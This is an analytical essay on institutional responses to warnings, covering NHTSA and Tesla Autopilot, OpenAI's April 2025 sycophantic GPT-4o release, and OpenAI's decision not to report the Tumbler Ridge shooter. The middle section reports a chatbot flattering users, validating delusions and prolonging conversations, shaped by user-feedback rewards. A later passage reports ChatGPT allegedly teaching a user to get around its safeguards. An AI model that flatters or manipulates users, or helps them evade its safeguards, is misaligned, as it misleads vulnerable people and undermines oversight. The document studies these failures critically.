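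The two refusals differ. NHTSA accepted that distraction was a known problem and might affect drivers using these systems, then explained why it would not develop the method. That is nearly conclusive evidence of deliberate non-response. NHTSA gave no reason in the sentence about the defect investigation, so it may have doubted that Autopilot was dangerous enough to warrant action.

Tesla never formally replied to the NTSB. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained about this in a public letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021. According to IndustryWeek, she wrote that the other five carmakers had responded and described what they were doing. PBS reported that she also objected to Tesla testing more advanced software on public roads without first fixing the "very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes.

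Tesla had, however, told the NTSB that it believed limits on where a system operates "are not applicable" to Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. This position concerns who is responsible and does not deny that drivers misuse Autopilot. NHTSA's first investigation had found that Tesla's engineers considered during development that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep. So Tesla understood the warning about where Autopilot could be used and chose not to act on it. It partly addressed driver attention by tightening its warnings to drivers in 2016, before the NTSB made any recommendations.

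### How the NTSB grades replies

The NTSB gives each recommendation a number, a named recipient and a public status, which it updates as replies arrive. Federal law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The NTSB also asks companies to reply, but they don't have to.

The NTSB lists a recommendation as "Open" while it still wants action, but it can close one even if the recipient hasn't solved the problem. In 1999 it closed a recommendation on collision warnings for trucks as "Unacceptable Action" because the Department of Transportation had made so little progress. A recipient that disagrees can ask for "Closed—Reconsidered", as NHTSA did for both of the requests it refused in 2020.

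These were some of the grades in February 2021:

| Recommendation | Recipient | Reply | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify that carmakers limit where their systems work | NHTSA | Refused in writing, twice | Open—Unacceptable Response |
| Limit where the system works | Five other carmakers | Described their steps | Open—Acceptable Response |
| Limit where the system works | Tesla | No formal reply | Open—Unacceptable Response |
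| Investigate Autopilot for a defect | NHTSA | Refused in writing | Open—Initial Response Received |
| Require a safety plan before companies test self-driving cars | Arizona | None recorded | Open—Await Response |

The grades show that NHTSA had been warned about Autopilot, so it could not later claim ignorance. The dated replies show who answered and when.

The grades are less reliable about everything else. NHTSA sent reasons and Tesla sent no formal reply, yet both got "Unacceptable Response". NHTSA's refusal to investigate Autopilot still had a neutral grade seven months later. The NTSB also grades replies to its own advice, so a bad grade shows that the NTSB was dissatisfied, not that the recipient was wrong. And because each recommendation combines a warning with a remedy, a recipient who believed the warning but thought the remedy unworkable could get the same grade as one who didn't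 believe the warning at all. An investigator has to read the letters to tell which was the case.

### From investigation to recall

NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, less than 14 months after writing that none was warranted. It did so because of a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents.

By June 2022 NHTSA had identified 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. The NTSB had warned in 2017 that hands on the wheel are a poor measure of a driver's attention.

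NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with Autopilot, for a software update that strengthened the warnings to drivers. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add the warnings. Even so, Tesla's recall notice stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

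NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
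| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes in the top row, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. In 59 of those, the driver would have had at least five seconds. One Tesla hit the side of a turning truck on a rural highway in Virginia in July 2023, seven years after Brown died in the same kind of crash.

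These counts do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA based its finding mainly on how avoidable the crashes were. It also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that does so much of the driving.

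### After the recall

NHTSA immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the original and updated software in when the warnings began. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether the update worked. NHTSA describes the update as meant to improve warnings and reduce confusion about whether Autopilot was on, whereas the NTSB had asked for a system that would not switch on outside the conditions it was designed for.

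In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a more capable system that still needs a driver's supervision. According to a Xinhua report carried by 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto, 2026), the agency acted because of 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

The NTSB's complaint now extends beyond Tesla. In March 2026 the board reported on two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, killed three people, and it listed "insufficient federal oversight" among the safety issues (NTSB, 2026). One member, Thomas Chapman, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", according to Reuters (Shepardson, 2026). NHTSA answered that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations.

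On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Neither Tesla nor NHTSA can respond to warnings about this car by citing a driver's duty to pay attention.

### Why NHTSA took so long

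A shortage of data is a fair explanation for January 2017, when NHTSA had one fatal crash in Florida to study and about 44,000 of the cars were on the road. It is a weaker explanation for June 2020. By then the NTSB had investigated four Autopilot crashes, three of them fatal, and four of the ten emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA later listed as grounds for opening its investigation had already happened.

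NHTSA could have had more data if it had asked. It had used subpoenas and a special order to get records from Tesla in its first investigation. The NTSB recommended compulsory crash reports in 2017, but NHTSA did not order them until June 2021. More than half of the 956 crashes it eventually reviewed were reported under that order. Some of the data shortage in 2020 therefore resulted from an earlier choice not to collect the data, though the letters contain no evidence that NHTSA delayed the order to avoid bad news.

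Limited resources probably slowed NHTSA down. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2015 that weak data and analysis were undermining NHTSA's search for defects, and in 2023 that the agency was missing its own deadlines for investigations. These problems could help explain why the second Autopilot investigation took more than two years to produce a recall, but they don't explain why NHTSA waited until 2021 to open it, since in 2016 the agency had opened an investigation within eight weeks of Brown's death.

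NHTSA faced a legal obstacle to setting a general standard, because it would have had to write one objective test for very different systems. But it could act on Autopilot without a standard. It had noted in 2017 that foreseeable misuse can be a defect, and it relied on the same principle to obtain the recall.

The remaining explanation is a policy preference, which NHTSA more or less stated. It told the NTSB that it would handle lower levels of automation by watching for defects and enforcing the law rather than writing new rules. The NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it means waiting for problems to occur. In McConnell and 't Hart's terms, NHTSA's inaction looks more ideological than imposed.

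Party politics only partly explains NHTSA's approach. The agency closed its first investigation on the last full day of the Obama administration, refused the NTSB's requests under Trump and opened the second investigation under Biden. In Trump's second term, it has investigated Full Self-Driving, and the administration is drafting safety requirements for autonomous vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Under both parties, NHTSA has mostly investigated Level 2 systems rather than written rules for them. In March 2026, Homendy was still saying that "in a perfect world" NHTSA would set minimum performance standards.

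The order of NHTSA's reasons also suggests a preference. In the part of its first reply that the NTSB quotes, NHTSA mentioned no technical difficulty and said only that it had no plans and would rely on enforcement. It listed many difficulties in 2020, after the NTSB had asked again. NHTSA may have studied the problem in between, as its letter implies, or it may have looked for reasons to support a decision it had already made. Internal drafts from before the first reply could show which.

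## OpenAI's release of a flattering ChatGPT model in April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, even when they are wrong or planning something unwise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model produces answers that look better to the people rating them without being better.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version praised weak ideas extravagantly, and it could also reinforce users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

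NHTSA had put its refusals in letters to the NTSB. No such correspondence is public for OpenAI's decision, so the evidence comes mainly from two post-mortems that the company published within a week and from employees who talked to reporters months later.

### The checks before release

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this change and others had each looked beneficial on their own. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

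The update then went through these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Trial on a small share of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
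| Expert testers' impressions ("vibe checks") | How the model came across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mostly used the results to track progress rather than to block a launch.

### OpenAI's two explanations

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention the testers' doubts or any decision to overrule them. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, criticised this explanation as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May.

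In the second post-mortem, OpenAI said it could have withheld the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because the users in the trial had responded well. It called the launch "the wrong call".

An investigator who read only the first post-mortem would have concluded that nobody noticed a training error in time. The second still has "missed" in its title, but it shows that the people deciding on the launch had considered the testers' doubts. OpenAI had little reason to invent this, since it makes the company look worse.

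The favourable numbers were also weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because people tend to like flattery. If nine in ten flattering updates would win a user trial, and so would nine in ten updates that were really better, winning the trial would not help OpenAI tell which kind it had. The company needed to find out what was bothering the testers, and neither post-mortem mentions anyone asking them.

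### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

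A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off to the team. The reporters explain that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. They do not make clear whether the team described HH that way before the launch. Three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

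This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But the company also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts could be true if the channel was about sycophancy in general and the testers' feedback on HH never used the word.

In *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025), people who worked on GPT-4o said some staff had warned that overusing signals from users could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on those signals for later updates because the signals had made the model so popular. The report does not give the date of the warnings or name anyone who received them.

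| Fact | Who disclosed it | Effect on the attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers had doubts, and OpenAI considered withholding the update | OpenAI | Rules out a warning that never arrived |
| OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o | OpenAI | Makes it likelier that decision-makers could interpret the doubts |
| Model Behavior set up a channel about sycophancy | Three unnamed employees | Suggests that testers had identified the problem, if the channel concerned HH |
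| Trial users returned to HH more often | Four unnamed employees | Supplies a commercial reason to release it |
| Staff warned that overusing user signals could be unsafe | Unnamed people who worked on the model | Suggests a chosen safety risk, if the warning reached whoever approved HH |

OpenAI's own statements alone therefore show that it heard the testers' concerns and overruled them. The claim that it knowingly accepted a danger depends on unnamed sources. The three employees and the four may include some of the same people. All of them spoke after the harm had become public, so hindsight may have affected their memories.

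Some evidence for the commercial motive comes from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who told the Times that OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to measure how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. This is only weak evidence (a "straw in the wind" in process tracing), since most consumer companies track the same thing. OpenAI says its user trials measure "usage patterns," among other things, but does not mention daily returns as a reason for the launch.

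### Was "felt off" a clear warning?

The testers gave a warning of some kind, and it reached the people who could stop the launch. The dispute is about whether those people understood it.

If the testers said only that the model felt slightly off, their warning was poor, because it named no harm and could have described a model that was too chatty as well as one that encouraged delusions. The decision-makers would then have missed most of the warning and discounted the rest. They could fairly complain that it was vague, but they could also have asked for more detail.

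If the testers said that HH flattered people and kept them talking, they had clearly warned about the behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the fault was recognisable without a numerical measure. Releasing HH anyway would mean either that the decision-makers thought the testers were exaggerating, which is disbelief, or that they accepted the fault in exchange for a more popular model, which is a deliberate non-response.

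Even then, they would have chosen to release an annoying or dishonest product, which is different from choosing to endanger people. Neither newspaper reports any warning before the launch that HH itself could harm users' mental health. OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

OpenAI most likely disbelieved the testers, because it trusted its measurements more than their impressions. That interpretation would change if a message surfaced from before the launch in which someone accepted that HH was sycophantic and argued for releasing it. It would also change if the person who made the decision were identified, which neither OpenAI nor the Times has done.

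### Why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy

OpenAI had good reasons to have a sycophancy test by April 2025. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The company also had broader warnings about emotional dependence. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people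 for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unwell people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but it was a reason to be careful about treating frequent use as a sign of success.

A more specific warning came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar", but his remarks don't show that anyone connected it with the update the company was about to launch.

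All this makes the missing test look negligent, but it is less clear that OpenAI had earlier chosen not to look for sycophancy. The Times reports that work on sycophancy tests was already under way, and nobody has described a decision to leave them out of the launch process, let alone one made to avoid a bad result. OpenAI seems to have given the tests too low a priority. A test might not have prevented the launch either, because the rules at the time allowed OpenAI to record a bad result and launch the model anyway.

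After launch, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of psychological distress. When its safety team analysed a sample after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure shows how many vulnerable people were using it rather than how many it had harmed.

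### The withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

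The rollback was quick, but the version OpenAI restored, a March version known as GG, had some of the same problem. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. They write that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding, though they do not attribute this to anyone.

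The return to GG is better evidence of deliberate non-response than the launch of HH is. Altman's post shows that OpenAI's head thought recent versions were too sycophantic, but OpenAI made GG the default again. The choice may still have been reasonable as a stopgap, since GG was milder than HH and OpenAI was working on fixes. An older version would have been safer if the fixes were going to take months.

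Other versions of GPT-4o may have mattered more than HH, because HH was available to everyone for only a few days and people used the others for much longer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The Times does not link most of the cases to a particular version, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

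### Whether the new rules held

On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release. It committed to blocking launches when testers' impressions suggested behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

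The commitment to block launches directly addresses the April decision, but it doesn't specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so managers who want to launch can still decide that the objections are too weak. The thresholds in safety frameworks at least aim to settle these questions beforehand. The explicit approval may prove more useful than the commitment to block launches, because it should leave a record of who overruled whom.

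GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major model after the promises. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations. Many users disliked its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Innovation Attorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that OpenAI retired several variants of GPT-4o in February 2026.

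By October 2025, the commercial pressure had returned. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and, according to the Journal report reposted by Low, asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

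The memos do not show that OpenAI broke its promises, because it had never promised to stop using feedback or seeking more users. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user signals from having too much influence, and that it balanced them with expert review. Executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, but those employees reportedly wanted time to improve it, and the report does not mention sycophancy. Neither newspaper describes a later launch in which testers objected to a model's behaviour and the user numbers looked good, so as far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI's commitment to block such a launch has not been tested.

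State officials have since raised the same conflict. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports that they asked AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they warned that sycophantic answers had harmed people with no earlier vulnerability as well as children and the mentally ill. The letter had no legal force, but it makes it hard for the companies to claim later that they were not warned.

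In June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Those documents could include the Slack messages that are now known only from employees' memories. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections and that no system could be perfect.

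Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production, but this general claim doesn't establish who approved HH. It also accuses OpenAI both of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and of acting "despite knowing the danger", so the state can argue either negligence or a deliberate choice.

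## OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user to police

OpenAI apparently had no rule for how strong testers' doubts had to be to stop the launch of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, but it did have one for when to tell the police about a user. In June 2025 it applied that rule to a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, and it banned the account without contacting the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school.

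### The decision in June 2025

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the matter. Over several days the user described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

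In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed that human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to police (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold. The letter does not mention any disagreement among staff or name the person who decided. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

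People suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), this claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The Journal's February report refers only to "leaders" and does not name Altman.

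### How OpenAI worded its rule

OpenAI has described the rule several times, in slightly different words. A spokeswoman told the Journal what the rule required in June 2025. Gizmodo summarised a public description from later that year, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a version from after the shooting.

| Version | When OpenAI would tell the police |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025, as described in February 2026 | The activity poses a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" |
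| Later in 2025 | A reviewer who finds an imminent threat to others can report it |
| February 2026 | There is an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same allowance |

OpenAI kept the requirement that a threat be imminent through every change. It mainly changed the evidence that reviewers need. It added an allowance for users who don't mention a target, means and timing, so its reviewers had probably been looking for those details before. O'Leary's letter also suggests this. The rule required an imminent "risk", which a person can pose without describing a plan to a chatbot, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had found no imminent "planning".

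O'Leary also wrote that, under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. The two versions of the rule therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same conversations, even though they share most of their wording.

An investigator should also ask when OpenAI revised the criteria. The letter says that OpenAI had begun working on them with outside experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned, starting with those that had divided its staff. The letter doesn't say whether anyone did this or suggested it. Whether to do so would have been a separate decision from the one in June.

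### The case for a high bar

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. People write to chatbots about violence for many reasons, including fiction, history and anger they will never act on. OpenAI added in its April post that automated systems can detect worrying signs without fully capturing intent or nuance.

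Attackers are also rare, so even under a good rule, most of the people referred to police would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers closely examine 2,000 accounts a year, four of which belong to people who will attempt serious violence. Under a strict rule they refer 100 accounts, including one of the four, and under a looser rule they refer 1,000, including three. The looser rule leads to the referral of two more attackers and 898 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 449 for each extra attacker.

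Whether a referral is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. A quiet check of police records does the person very little harm, while an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis could itself be dangerous. As with false alarms in intelligence, many weak referrals might also lead the police to take later ones less seriously.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts a 2026 case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies guilt and says OpenAI handed over only the man's side of the conversation. Depending on whether the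 accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child or led to an innocent man being detained over something he typed.

### The case for a lower one

Requiring that a threat be imminent makes sense when an observer can keep watching and act as the danger gets closer. OpenAI was about to ban the account and lose its best way of monitoring the user. It had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary admitted in the letter that the system failed to catch this user's second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI therefore missed any warning signs in the second account, whereas it had seen the warning in June and decided not to report it.

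The Journal reports that police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers could see only her conversations, so they had to judge whether a threat was credible without knowing that history, and the police hadn't seen the conversations. This is a good argument for passing more cases to someone who can check them. It doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew a good deal about the danger and the guns had been returned.

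The shooting came eight months after the ban, which suggests that imminence was the wrong test. US prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring in the attack and allege that he and the shooter discussed preparations from November 2025. Those messages don't establish when she first thought of it. But if the planning began around then, OpenAI was right in June that no attack was imminent, and correctly applying its rule would still have meant not reporting her to police.

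OpenAI's policy on police requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows the company to disclose a user's data in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. However, the policy covers requests from governments, and police can't request conversations they don't know about.

OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. Since July 2026, it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge user was 17 when OpenAI banned her, but parental controls did not exist until autumn of that year.

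### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If ChatGPT still had only the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, that would be roughly one referral for every 2.5 million users. Comparing referrals with the number of accounts that reviewers examined would be more useful, but OpenAI has not published that number. Rijo points out that OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or outcome. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the revised rule increased referrals or how many of them were false alarms.

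OpenAI is much more exact about other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat of violence. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 with "relevant data", but has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts.

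### Received, understood, believed

OpenAI clearly received the warning. Its own system produced it, reviewers read it, and on the Journal's account the question reached the company's leaders.

The reviewers probably understood it too. They banned the account and discussed whether to call the police, which they probably would not have done if they had thought the posts were harmless. It is less certain how much the leaders understood. They may have read the conversations, or only a two-line summary that made several days of posts about shooting people sound like a routine violation.

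The leaders' beliefs about the danger are the hardest thing to establish. OpenAI said it found no "credible and imminent planning", but a threat can fail that standard either because it is not credible or because it is not imminent.

| What a leader might have believed | What the rule required | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The posts were fantasy | No referral | Disbelieved warning |
| The user might become violent, but not soon | No referral | Deliberate non-response, within the rule |
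| The user might attack soon | Referral, on OpenAI's account of the rule | Deliberate non-response, against the rule |

OpenAI's statement, if it is true, rules out the last row but fits both of the others. The allegation about the two reviewers doesn't settle the matter either. According to McIntyre, they thought the threat was credible, which would put them in the second or third row, but McIntyre does not say whether they thought it was imminent. The leaders may also have disagreed with the reviewers.

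The last row seems the least likely. OpenAI had little to gain by protecting a user it was banning anyway, though it had an interest in not becoming known for reporting its customers. No public evidence so far shows that a leader accepted that an attack was close. Choosing between the first two rows would require seeing the reviewers' written recommendation and the leaders' reply. Ideally, the form for such decisions would have separate boxes for "credible" and "imminent".

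### A deliberate decision and an accepted risk

The decision was deliberate in the ordinary sense, because employees proposed calling the police and leaders rejected the proposal. But the leaders knowingly accepted only the risk they perceived, which may have been much smaller than the real one. For example, a leader who read the posts and put the chance of violence at 1 in 1,000 would have knowingly accepted a small risk without expecting a school shooting, although hindsight bias makes the two easy to confuse. The difference could also matter in court, since recklessness depends on the risk a person knew about.

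*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, is right that the company made a choice but goes too far when it says that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". All the company is known to have had in June 2025 is a set of violent posts that its own staff interpreted in different ways.

Part of the choice was also made earlier, when the reporting rule was written. Whoever required a threat to be both credible and imminent almost certainly realized that OpenAI would not report some dangerous users because their threats were not imminent. If anyone at the company knowingly accepted a risk like the one at Tumbler Ridge, they may well have done so then, when considering users in general. The people applying the rule in June could follow it correctly without asking themselves whether they were willing to take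 that risk.

An inquiry that examined only the June decision might find that everyone had followed the procedure. Any inquiry should also find out who set the threshold for reporting users to police, how many dangerous users they expected it to miss, and whether staff who disagreed with the decision could appeal to anyone.

### Responses in Canada and in court

Solomon and three other federal ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April, Altman wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, as Fortune (2026) reported. The apology is weak evidence about whether the account met the rule in June 2025, because Altman could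 regret the outcome either way.

The federal government was still dissatisfied in September, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). An American journalist had published some of the shooter's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards. If the journalist is right, OpenAI has to answer for the chatbot's behaviour as well as for its decision not to report her to police. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had already used the case to argue that Canada should immediately bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law.

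Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California, and staff and students who were at the school filed 30 more at the start of September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits and said it had walked away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages to pay for the recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

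By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge to dismiss all of them. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

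None of these arguments depends on what OpenAI's leaders believed in June 2025. As in the Blue Bell ice cream case, the judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true for now. If OpenAI wins on the question of duty, the case could end without anyone testing the allegation that leaders overruled their reviewers.

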